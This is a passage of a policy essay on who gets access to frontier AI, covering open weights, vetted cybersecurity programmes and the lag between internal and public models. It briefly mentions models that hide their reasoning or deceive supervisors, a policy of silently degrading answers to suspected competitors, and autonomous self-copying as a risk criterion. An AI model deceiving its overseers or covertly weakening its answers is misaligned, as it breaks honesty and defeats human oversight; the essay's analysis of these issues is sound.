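Anthropic's constitution for Claude states the company's mission as ensuring that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI, which is a promise about safety rather than access. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to the public but offers the less restricted Mythos 5.2 only to vetted users. Google's mission, to organise the world's information and make it universally accessible and useful, is decades older than its AI models, and Google could fulfil it with a good search engine.

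A company can also reduce access without telling the customer. In the July 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski recalls an Anthropic policy that could silently make its AI's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic changed course after researchers objected, but Konwinski is troubled that the company assumed the decision was its own to make. A newspaper investigating an AI developer would have particular reason to worry, since it couldn't easily tell whether a weak answer had been sabotaged.

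The table compares the main promises.

| Promise | Access or benefits | Model | Date | Price | Can the company withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Benefits | AGI | None | None | It grants no access to withdraw |
| Altman's principles | Access | "Truly general AI" | None | None | Yes, for the sake of "resilience" |
| Lehane's "Right to AI" | Access | Useful tools, not the most advanced | Free versions already exist | Free | Yes, unless a law prevents it |
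| Altman's universal basic compute | Access, or money from resale | GPT-7 | None | Apparently free | He didn't say |
| Zuckerberg's essay | Access | Personal superintelligence | "The next few years" | Free version, with an auction for more | Yes, Meta runs the service |

No customer could take any of these promises to a court, and only Lehane's describes something that people can already use.

### Public entitlements

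Companies and their critics both compare AI with electricity. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, describe power lines reaching rural American towns in the 1920s and improving life there, unevenly at first. Frazier, by contrast, blames poor policy for making rural Americans wait decades for electricity, and argues that Congress should not make them wait again.

Frazier's remedy is a "Token Floor". Congress would set up an AI Access Fund, and the Treasury would buy AI use in bulk from certified providers. Every American would get a monthly allowance of tokens to use with any certified provider. Frazier imagines Maria, who owns a taqueria in Laredo. Her landlord's lawyer used AI to draft her eviction notice, while her free chatbot cuts her off after five exchanges. With the allowance, she could get legal help from one company's model and business advice from another's.

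Because the tokens would work with any certified provider, no single company could cut Maria off from AI. The government would have more influence, because an administration could refuse to certify a company whose model gave unwelcome answers, or stop funding the allowance. An independent certifier and a fixed formula for the allowance would help with these problems. Congress would also have to decide whether officials could see which provider each person used.

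Frazier suggests two ways to pay for this but doesn't estimate the cost. An allowance of $5 a month for each of about 340 million Americans would cost roughly $20 billion a year. At the $40 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Mythos 5.2, $5 buys 125,000 tokens, about as much text as a long novel. That would be plenty for help with an eviction notice, but too little for an AI agent to work through thousands of government contracts. With bulk discounts and cheaper models, the same money would buy more tokens, but the allowance would still provide only a minimum level of access, well short of parity.

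One of Frazier's funding options is a levy on the revenue of large frontier developers, which might pass some of the cost on to paying customers. The other is to redirect money from the Universal Service Fund, which helps pay for broadband. That seems self-defeating where connections are poor, because people would have tokens but no good way to use them.

A government could instead buy everyone a subscription to one company's chatbot, much as the House of Representatives has bought Copilot licences for some of its staff. This would be simpler to run, and people would know what they were getting. At $20 a month, subscriptions for the whole US population would cost about $82 billion a year before any discount, though many people would never use theirs. The bigger drawback is that a company with a contract that size would have good reason not to annoy the government, while most citizens would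 rely on its model to scrutinise the government.

### Publicly built models

Governments could also pay for models of their own. A Chatham House essay collected the proposals circulating in 2024. Britain's Labour Party, then in opposition, wanted to increase the budget of the government's AI taskforce tenfold and build a publicly owned "BritGPT". American researchers called for "public option AI", with far more money for a national pool of computing power and data. The European Union had created a consortium, ALT-EDIC, to provide public language resources for training models.

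The essay's best evidence that public-spirited projects can build large models is BLOOM, which the BigScience consortium released in July 2022. More than 1,000 researchers worked on the model, which handles 46 languages and was comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3. But GPT-3 was already two years old by then, and catching up has since become much more expensive. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars, and says that universities can hardly get access to state-of-the-art systems.

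He nevertheless wants governments, philanthropists and companies to jointly fund a "research commons" with frontier-scale compute. He admits that its budget wouldn't match those of the largest labs, and hopes that scarcity will push its researchers towards methods the labs overlook. The commons would produce scientists who understand frontier AI and don't work for its developers, and courts and legislatures badly need such scientists. It is less likely to give ordinary citizens a model as good as the government's.

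California came close to creating a public computing cluster for startups, researchers and community groups. The cluster, CalCompute, was part of SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed. Tech Policy Press points out that OpenAI, which now advocates a "Right to AI", lobbied for the veto. The bill also required audits and set other safety rules, and OpenAI may have objected mainly to a state making such rules, so its lobbying doesn't show that it opposed public compute.

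Public ownership changes who controls access but doesn't guarantee it. If a ministry runs the national model, the government can read the logs, rewrite the safeguards and close accounts, the same powers that critics fear in a company. An independent body, like those that run some public broadcasters, would be safer. Publishing the model's weights would be safer still, because no later government could take the model back.

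### Why open weights can't be taken back

Companies can change their free versions and legislatures can cut budgets, but neither can switch off a model that someone has already downloaded. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would not have affected a copy of an open model running on a newspaper's own servers.

Open weights also offer privacy that a supplier can't revoke. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that a closed developer's assurances of confidentiality are only "parchment guarantees". With an open model, users can keep their questions and documents on their own machines, so an opposition party could plan a campaign or court case without leaving logs for a developer or the governing party to read. It could also test the model for hidden biases before relying on it, and retrain it for its own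 work. When the article appeared, developers had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

Critics have good reason to fear this permanence. AI Frontiers concedes that a developer may be unable to withdraw an open model if its dangers come to light only after release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* adds that developers alone decide whether to release a model, with no shared standards to guide them. This is awkward for anyone who supports open weights as a remedy for concentrated power, because a handful of executives make an irreversible choice that affects everyone.

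### How the political argument has changed

Howard's 2023 essay opposed *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed government standards for developing the most powerful models. Many of its authors had ties to OpenAI and Google. Howard argued that a model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, and that nobody can make such a device incapable of harm. He concluded that a regulator who insists on safety must deny the public the full model and allow only a restricted service such as ChatGPT.

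People inside the companies would still have the full model. They could retrain it, study how it works and use it to build better ones, so their lead would grow. Anyone who wanted power would then try to steal the weights or get a job with access to them. A board that licensed developers might become the most powerful group in the world. Howard preferred to regulate risky uses of AI, such as in medicine, and to require disclosure when someone connects it to sensitive infrastructure.

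Part of this has dated badly. Howard thought controls would fail because a rival could train its own model for about $100 million, which even the smallest company on the Fortune Global 2000 could afford, and because gamers could pool their graphics chips. On Konwinski's figures, far fewer organisations could train a rival model today. This undermines Howard's claim that control is futile, but it makes his fear of concentration more pressing. Howard also expected regulators to confine the public to limited services, but developers have mostly done so themselves, for commercial and safety reasons.

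An August 2025 article in AI Frontiers described an unspoken consensus among American developers to release open models behind the frontier and keep their best models closed. OpenAI had released the weights of GPT-OSS, its first open language model in about five years, two days before launching the stronger, closed GPT-5. The article warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies rent essential tools from a few companies. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Its author would accept a requirement that outsiders test frontier models before release.

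The default depends on evidence, which has changed since the article was published. According to the article, even the best models of its time gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Within a year, Anthropic was restricting models because of their cybersecurity capabilities, and the US government had a process for identifying models with dangerous cyber skills. Someone who accepted the article's test in 2025 could apply it to a model like Mythos today and decide against publishing the weights.

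Konwinski's essay from July 2026 is more cautious than either. He accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he rejects "openness at all costs". He objects to a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can reach the best models only by joining a few secretive companies. He points to the internet, which telecom and computing companies might have closed. Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee helped keep it open with protocols and a web that anyone could build on. Konwinski thinks safety comes from many people finding and correcting mistakes, as in medicine and aviation. His internet analogy is limited because a university could afford to run an early web server but can't afford to train a frontier model.

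### Who will keep releasing them?

Nobody can withdraw an open model, but its developer can decline to publish the next one. Anyone who relied on Meta's openness would have had to change plans at least twice between 2024 and 2026. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", but a year later Fortune (2025) reported that he was warning about the risks. TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto* recounts that Meta seemed to abandon open models early in 2026 and then promised in August to "resume releasing some". The same day, it launched Muse Glimmer, a family of open models small enough to run on a laptop. According to Fortune (2026), it also plans to publish the weights of the larger Muse Spark 1.2.

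Developers release open models largely when it suits their business. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) explains one common motive, giving away one product to increase demand for another that the company sells, and defends it as ordinary competition. AI Frontiers questions whether the practice will last, and suggests that only firms with other lucrative businesses may be able to afford to share frontier models, perhaps only for a time.

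Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which adds a political risk. Truth on the Market quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warning that "open source is not open season on American IP". The US government couldn't delete the copies Americans already have, but it could discourage companies from hosting new ones. Unless a law required developers to release their internal models, users of open weights would depend on developers that still chose to publish them.

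### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open models are some months behind the best closed models available to the public. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay from August 2026, puts the gap at about six months and says it has held for several years. This is one essayist's estimate rather than a measurement, and the gap may be shrinking. Fortune describes models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot as "uncomfortably close to the American frontier", and *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) refers to a recent development that seemed to close much of the gap. Developers' internal models may be further ahead than the closed models they release.

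Astral Codex Ten describes the six-month gap between closed and open models as reassuring, because if closed models are safe and open ones turn out to be dangerous, people will already have had six months of warnings and help from the closed models. But a government with the best closed model would have the same head start over an opposition party with an open one. Supporters of open weights therefore can't easily use the gap to argue that release is safe while also claiming that release puts citizens on equal terms with the powerful.

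A six-month lag would matter more in some conflicts than in others. The gradual executive coups that Davidson describes take years, and an opposition lawyer with a six-month-old model could still find the legal flaw in an emergency decree. The lag would hurt a newspaper's security team more if attackers had a model that could find vulnerabilities the team's own model missed.

Hardware adds to the disadvantage. The weights may cost nothing to download, but Goodman cites a 2024 US Commerce Department report that found that access to compute was a significant chokepoint for innovation with open models. Muse Glimmer will run on a journalist's laptop, while the most capable open models generally need expensive servers, which most users would have to rent. If the company that owns the servers turned a customer away, the customer could take the same model to another company or country, which nobody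 can do with a closed model.

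## Restricted access: the case for vetted users first

Supporters of restricted access can agree that it's dangerous for one small group to have powerful AI to itself, but they object to guaranteeing broad access. A developer may learn what a model can do only after training it, so if the public has a right to every new model, a dangerous capability could reach everyone before anyone has prepared for it. These supporters would first give the model to a few known users, let them prepare, and then widen access.

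### Four reasons to hold back

Some capabilities let a single user do enormous damage, even if many well-meaning people have the same model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control. An attacker with such a model needs much less expertise, and a flaw in widely used software exposes everyone who runs it.

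Biology raises the same worry. Anthropic tested the later Mythos 5 on a step in designing the viruses that deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at the task without explicit training for it. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Defenders also need time to confirm that a flaw is real, write a fix and get users to install it, while an attacker can start work at once. If both sides get a model on the same day, the attacker has the advantage. A head start for defenders can't last long, though. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within six to twelve months. This is therefore an argument for delaying public access, and it gets weaker as rivals catch up.

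Broad access would also make it easier for rivals to copy a better model by training their own on its answers, which is known as distillation. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to do this to Claude in authoritarian countries, and it warns that the copies could lack safeguards. But distillation also threatens the developer's income, so outsiders should be more sceptical when a company cites it as a safety reason for restricting access.

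Finally, there may not be enough computing power for everyone. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge extra until it had more capacity. Shortages still limit customers' access. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Pro subscribers must buy credits to use Fable or Mythos models, and subscribers to the larger Max and Ultra plans can use up to half their weekly allowance on them.

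These reasons don't all support the same restrictions. The dangers of hacking and biological weapons justify limits in those fields, but they are no reason to stop a lawyer from using the best model to challenge an emergency decree. Concerns about distillation and scarce compute apply to every use, including legal research, so restrictions based on them could limit the work that courts, political parties and newspapers most need.

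### Who got Mythos

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven named outside partners. Seven were large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom) and two were security firms (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The others were the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Partners were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

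In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Many others wanted access. In *Cut Off*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht describes how cybersecurity start-ups, consultants and allied governments found only a limited selection of US corporations on the first list. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. By June, more than 200 companies and governments had it.

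None of Glasswing's eleven named partners is a legislature, a court or a newspaper. That makes sense for a project meant to protect software, because Anthropic chose partners by how many people would suffer if their software failed. Glasswing could serve as a model for Forethought's trusted actors only with a different admission test, which would be whether an institution can hold the powerful to account. Google is a partial exception among the partners, because it builds competing models and could have noticed if Anthropic had exaggerated.

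The participants found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, the internet company Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model found in a comparable scan of version 148.

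Fixing flaws is slower than finding them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* programme, the rival to Glasswing, includes a project to repair open-source software. The project has identified 1,885 issues in 65 projects and produced 661 patches, of which the maintainers have accepted 458. Some of the issues may be false alarms, but many real ones are probably still unfixed. Three security organisations concluded in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI. A few months' head start helps Mozilla a lot because it can update its users' software quickly, but is much less useful to a hospital with equipment that nobody has updated in years.

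### From a restricted model to restricted uses

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public, saying its new safeguards were strong enough. Anthropic made that judgment itself, however well the safeguards work.

Like their 5.2 successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were one model with different safeguards. In Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When they detected one, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user was told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and that in the rest Fable performed about as well as Mythos. Fable was less useful to biologists because most biology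 requests went to the older model. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos users.

The public got a far better model than it would have if Anthropic had restricted the whole system, but it also had to accept more monitoring. To help detect attacks, Anthropic kept user data from both Fable and Mythos for 30 days, including data from business customers. The company promised to log every time a person looked at the data.

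Fable 5 launched nine weeks after Mythos Preview. Since then the two versions have come out together. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the joint release of the 5.1 models in September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the 5.2 models on 9 November. A journalist reading contracts now gets the same model on the same day as a vetted bank. This is the best evidence that starting with vetted users can lead to broad access, though it covers only the models Anthropic has chosen to release.

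Vetting has also become easier to pass. In October Anthropic opened three levels of access to applicants. Individuals can apply for the lowest, and the company aims to decide within two days. This partly answers the complaint that the vetted programmes left out volunteer maintainers of open-source code. A newspaper's security team could apply too. But applicants need a paid plan, and individuals must show government photo ID, which a programmer hiding from a hostile government may not want to do.

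### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI has taken a similar approach. CyberScoop reported that in April 2026 it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for security work, and required users to verify their identity. In August it divided Daybreak into two levels, Blue and Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) says many defenders had been complaining that AI models refused their requests.

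The Blue level barely helps with the most advanced of those requests. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often the company's models completed tasks such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with ordinary safeguards and 2 percent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only at the Red level, completed 95 percent. OpenAI designed the test, which measured willingness more than skill, but the result shows that a vetted institution can still get almost no help with these tasks if it has only Blue access.

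| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Entry level | Defense Access, for organisations and individuals | Blue, for organisations and individuals |
| More offensive work | Red Team Access, for organisations only, with up to 75 users | Red, for organisations only, with rare exceptions |
| Most restricted | Specialized Access, with up to 25 users | GPT-6 Cyber, for Red organisations with separate approval |
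| Who decides | Anthropic, working with the US government at the top level | OpenAI |

Anthropic mainly lifts safeguards for vetted users on a model that the public also uses, while OpenAI also trains separate models for security work. On OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, approved Blue users have the same safeguards as the public, and only Red users get fewer refusals. OpenAI says that no contract or purchase guarantees access to Daybreak.

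OpenAI has done more to address cost, offering $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to state and local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. This reaches well beyond the large companies that dominated Glasswing's first list. Still, OpenAI judges applicants partly on their ability to strengthen cybersecurity, and a small party or a court could have a strong claim to protection but be unable to show that ability.

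### Leicht's argument that access will narrow

Leicht doubts that better safeguards will eventually remove the need to restrict access, because security is only one of the reasons for restricting it. He expects three pressures to reinforce one another: security concerns, scarce compute, and a US government that learns to use access as a bargaining tool.

Leicht's economic argument starts from a difference between AI and ordinary software. Microsoft can sell another copy of a program at almost no extra cost, so it wants as many customers as possible. An AI developer needs expensive chips to serve each new customer, and when chips run short, serving one customer leaves less capacity for others. He thinks efficiency gains don't solve this, because they make last year's capabilities cheap, while firms competing with one another or defending against attackers need the best current model. He expects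 the best models to keep getting more expensive, and foreign governments and European businesses to be poorly placed to pay for them.

Leicht also describes the order in which users might get a new model. US security agencies would come first, and could delay its release or use it themselves. Trusted defenders, mostly American companies, would be next, followed by firms that had passed strict identity checks. Everyone else would use it through limited products, perhaps a few months after it was developed. They would get nearly unlimited access only once the model's successor had entered the same process.

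The public has fared better since then than Leicht feared. Fable 5 was available to any paying customer through Anthropic's API on the day it launched. Anthropic now charges $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, about a third of the $125 it set for Mythos Preview. A task may not be cheaper, since a model may use more tokens, but the lower price is evidence against the idea that each generation must cost more. Leicht was more accurate about politics, since the US government's order in June led Anthropic to disable both Fable and Mythos.

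He doesn't welcome the future he predicts. He wants governments to build far more data centres and to reduce the danger that justifies restrictions, for example by strengthening defences against biological attacks. He also proposes that American allies offer cheap energy to American companies that build data centres on their territory, in return for a contractual guarantee of frontier access. A company that broke the agreement would lose the power supply to an expensive data centre. If Washington ordered these companies to restrict allies' access, they would have a reason to lobby against the order.

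That is more enforceable than the promises in AI companies' essays. But the ally's government would hold the guarantee. Unless the contract also covered the country's legislature, courts and opposition, the deal could widen the gap between that government and its domestic critics.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI would go further and never release the strongest models. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. Outsiders might still benefit from finished products for business, science and mathematics.

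Products of this kind already exist. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model. The company's Claude Security product runs Mythos in the background to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. The customer can't ask Mythos to write an attack. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* includes services in which a partner's trained staff operate the model and customers receive only the result.

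This is a good compromise for repairing software, since most customers want the repair rather than the model. It is much less suited to political and legal work, because a court can't know in advance which questions a case will raise, and an opposition party needs advice on moves that no product designer anticipated. The developer would also decide which products to build, and it has little reason to build one for investigating AI developers.

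Meanwhile, the developer's own staff would have exclusive access to the general model, which Forethought warns against. Secrecy wouldn't necessarily make the models safe either. Some of the employees' fears are about models that hide their reasoning or deceive the people supervising them, which can also happen inside a company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anyone who wants to keep models internal to protect the public therefore needs a plan for monitoring the staff who use them. Forethought's fallback of sharing usage logs with several outside parties would be a start.

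### Maker, regulator and appeals body

Even under a generous programme of vetted access, one company makes the model, writes the rules for using it, decides who qualifies, and handles reapplications from those it has rejected. Critics object that no public regulator could combine these roles. A security firm rejected by Anthropic can reapply to the company after seven days. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

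Anthropic also has commercial interests. Axios points out that selective access lets developers make money from dangerous skills while keeping them away from criminals. Anthropic sells Claude Security, and it also decides which other security companies can use Mythos in their own products. It may decide fairly, but its competitors have to trust that it does.

Defenders of the companies can reply that somebody had to choose who got access in April 2026. Anthropic had a dangerous model and good reason to think rivals would soon have one, and waiting for a new public agency would have used up its head start. The developer also knows the model best. Rejected applicants can still use the public version, and access has widened from about 50 organisations to a programme that any individual security researcher with a paid plan can apply to join.

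This is a good defence of what Anthropic did in an emergency, but it is less convincing as a case for a permanent arrangement. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might be the ideal home for large-scale security work of this kind in the medium term. It now reviews applications for its highest level of access with the US government, but adding a second gatekeeper doesn't give rejected applicants an independent appeal.

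### A three-tier system under public control

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, by Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain of the SAFE AI Foundation, proposes that national AI safety institutes and an international standards body, rather than developers, sort AI systems into three tiers.

- Tier 1, for learning, would contain deliberately limited systems that anyone could use anonymously, ideally with open weights.
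- Tier 2, for exploration, would serve researchers and businesses with more capable systems. Identity checks and monitoring would increase with capability.
- Tier 3, for systems at or near the frontier, would be open only to vetted organisations with approved purposes. The operator would log all use and could cut it off.

The regulator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its intended use and safety record (S). The highest rating would determine the tier:

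T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A model of modest ability that could acquire resources and start copies of itself might therefore be placed in Tier 3 for its autonomy alone. The proposal represents breadth of access as a number X, from 0 for no access to 1 for unrestricted, anonymous downloads. X may not exceed a limit B(C, A, D, S), which falls or stays level as the first three risks rise, and rises or stays level as a system proves safer. Toh and Jain don't say how to calculate B, so the formula gives regulators a principle but no threshold.

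The rule would be much stricter than current practice, in which Anthropic and OpenAI sell frontier models to the public and restrict particular uses. Fable 5.2 is a frontier model, so its capability would put it in Tier 3, and the public would presumably lose access to it. Better safeguards wouldn't move it to a lower tier, because one high rating is enough to keep it in Tier 3. They could only broaden access as far as Tier 3 allows.

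Toh and Jain admit that restricting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer hands. They hope to limit this by keeping Tier 2 broad and admitting vetted researchers and auditors to Tier 3. Their examples of Tier 3 work are defence, aviation, finance and critical infrastructure, which would favour governments and large companies. Access would depend partly on "legitimate need", and a regulator could decide that holding a government to account qualifies. But national AI safety institutes are usually part of the executive, so an opposition party might have to ask the government it opposes for permission to use the best AI.

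## How far public models lag behind internal ones

Programmes like Glasswing and Daybreak cover models that a developer has decided to show to outsiders. The developer's own staff have usually had those models for weeks or months by then, and may also have better ones that no outsider has seen. Broad access is a weak check on a company if this lag is long, even when the company shares its older models widely.

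Developers don't routinely publish how long the lag is. Estimates rely on scattered dates, employees' statements to reporters, and outside evaluators' 2026 assessment of one company. These sources suggest that the public usually waits a few months, and that models now improve more in that time than they used to.

### Dated cases

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* gathers early examples from OpenAI's safety documents. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before it released the model. Testers had access to versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, roughly two and a half months before its launch in May. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, got o1-preview only nine days before launch.

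These testing periods are only a rough measure of the lag. OpenAI's staff must have had o1-preview before METR did, so the lag was at least nine days. But testers often worked with unfinished versions, so OpenAI did not have a finished GPT-4 for the whole seven months before its release.

The best-documented recent case is Mythos Preview. *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton's LessWrong essay of 24 November 2026, uses a METR chart that dates each Anthropic model by when most employees could use it. Most employees could use an early version of Mythos Preview in late February, about six weeks before the first vetted organisations got the model and about fifteen weeks before the public got Fable 5.

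The lag may be shorter or longer than fifteen weeks, depending on the task. A rival's public model could have matched Mythos Preview at some tasks before June. But in cybersecurity, Fable 5's safeguards still kept ordinary customers from repeating the bug-hunting that made Mythos Preview famous.

Other internal models have yet to be released. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. An OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. OpenAI published those results in early October, and Mills still described the model as unreleased on 24 November.

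| Model | First known use before release | Public access | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (recruitment of testers began) | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| GPT-4o | Early March 2024 (outside testers) | 13 May 2024 | About 2.5 months |
| o1-preview | 3 September 2024 (METR) | 12 September 2024 | At least 9 days |
| Mythos Preview | Late February 2026 (most Anthropic staff) | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 | About 15 weeks |
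| OpenAI's mathematics model | Early October 2026 (results published) | None by 24 November | At least 7 weeks |
| Claude research version | November 2026 (Riemann proof) | None by 24 November | Unknown |

Even this short a period of exclusive access may let a company build a lead that outlasts it. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex. He wrote in September that the Astra model was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available, and that it raised productivity so much that his team moved some plans forward by six months. This evidence depends on Sottiaux's own account, and he has an interest in praising his company's product.

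### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). To find out whether AI was speeding up AI research, METR had to compare released models with unreleased ones. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free tokens. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR reviewed data on performance, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

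The central measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results into one score. *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, takes the scores of several unreleased models from METR's appendix. The one METR calls Model 4 finished training in September or October and scored 178.6, compared with 174.5 for Opus 5.5, which was public. Anthropic had also finished a Model 2 in July and a Model 3 in August or September, so its staff were getting a new model about once a month.

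A single comparison could fall just before or just after a release, when the lag is unusual, so Brinton calculated the gap between the best internal and the best public model for each day from late February to late September. The gap averaged about 5 points, or 5.4 after accounting for the period when Fable was unavailable.

Anthropic's past progress allows a rough conversion of index points into months. *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* includes a statement by Anthropic that its earlier trend was about 13.6 points a year. At that rate, 5 points is a little over four months of progress. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which would be about 26 points a year and would make 5 points a little over two months of progress. The four-month figure describes how far ahead the staff were by the standards of earlier years, while the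 two-month figure is closer to how long the public would have to wait to catch up.

METR's speed-up estimate of 1.9 is uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Many of the tests, as Lorica points out, have clear right answers, which political or legal work often lacks, so a gap of 5 points might make a large difference to a programmer but very little to a committee clerk.

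The lag also affects what outsiders know about AI progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. The internal models make that view hard to defend. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a METR researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If specialists misjudge the pace from public evidence, a legislature relying on the same evidence will probably do no better.

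Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its stated purpose was to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the removals and whether its conclusions depended on the removed evidence. Readers therefore know roughly how strong the published case is, but they have to trust METR about the evidence they can't see.

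None of this includes the difference in inference compute. Liberty reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay. Giving ten newspaper reporters the same amount would cost $6,000 a day, or about $1.5 million over a working year. Mowshowitz quotes a much larger and looser estimate by the policy researcher Peter Wildeford that companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute with their AI as ordinary users do.

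### Why the same delay can matter more

A lag of three months sounds the same in any year, but how much capability it represents depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every *D* months and that the public waits *L* months for a model. The internal model is then ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

The following numbers are illustrative. If capability doubles every six months, a three-month lag in public release puts insiders ahead by a factor of 2^(3/6), or about 1.4. If it doubles every two months, the same lag puts them ahead by a factor of 2^(3/2), or about 2.8. To bring that factor down to 1.4, a company would have to release its models after one month.

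This affects any promise with a fixed delay. For example, a law that gave courts access to every model within three months of its completion might be adequate today but inadequate two years later, even if everyone complied.

The delay could also grow. Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast about AI, argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that release is becoming more burdensome for developers and less rewarding. He points out that to release a model, a company has to build safeguards and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, deal with lawyers, and train the model for tasks like designing slides, most of which its own researchers don't need. He adds that new releases may become unpopular once they visibly replace workers, and that a company might expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by serving today's customers.

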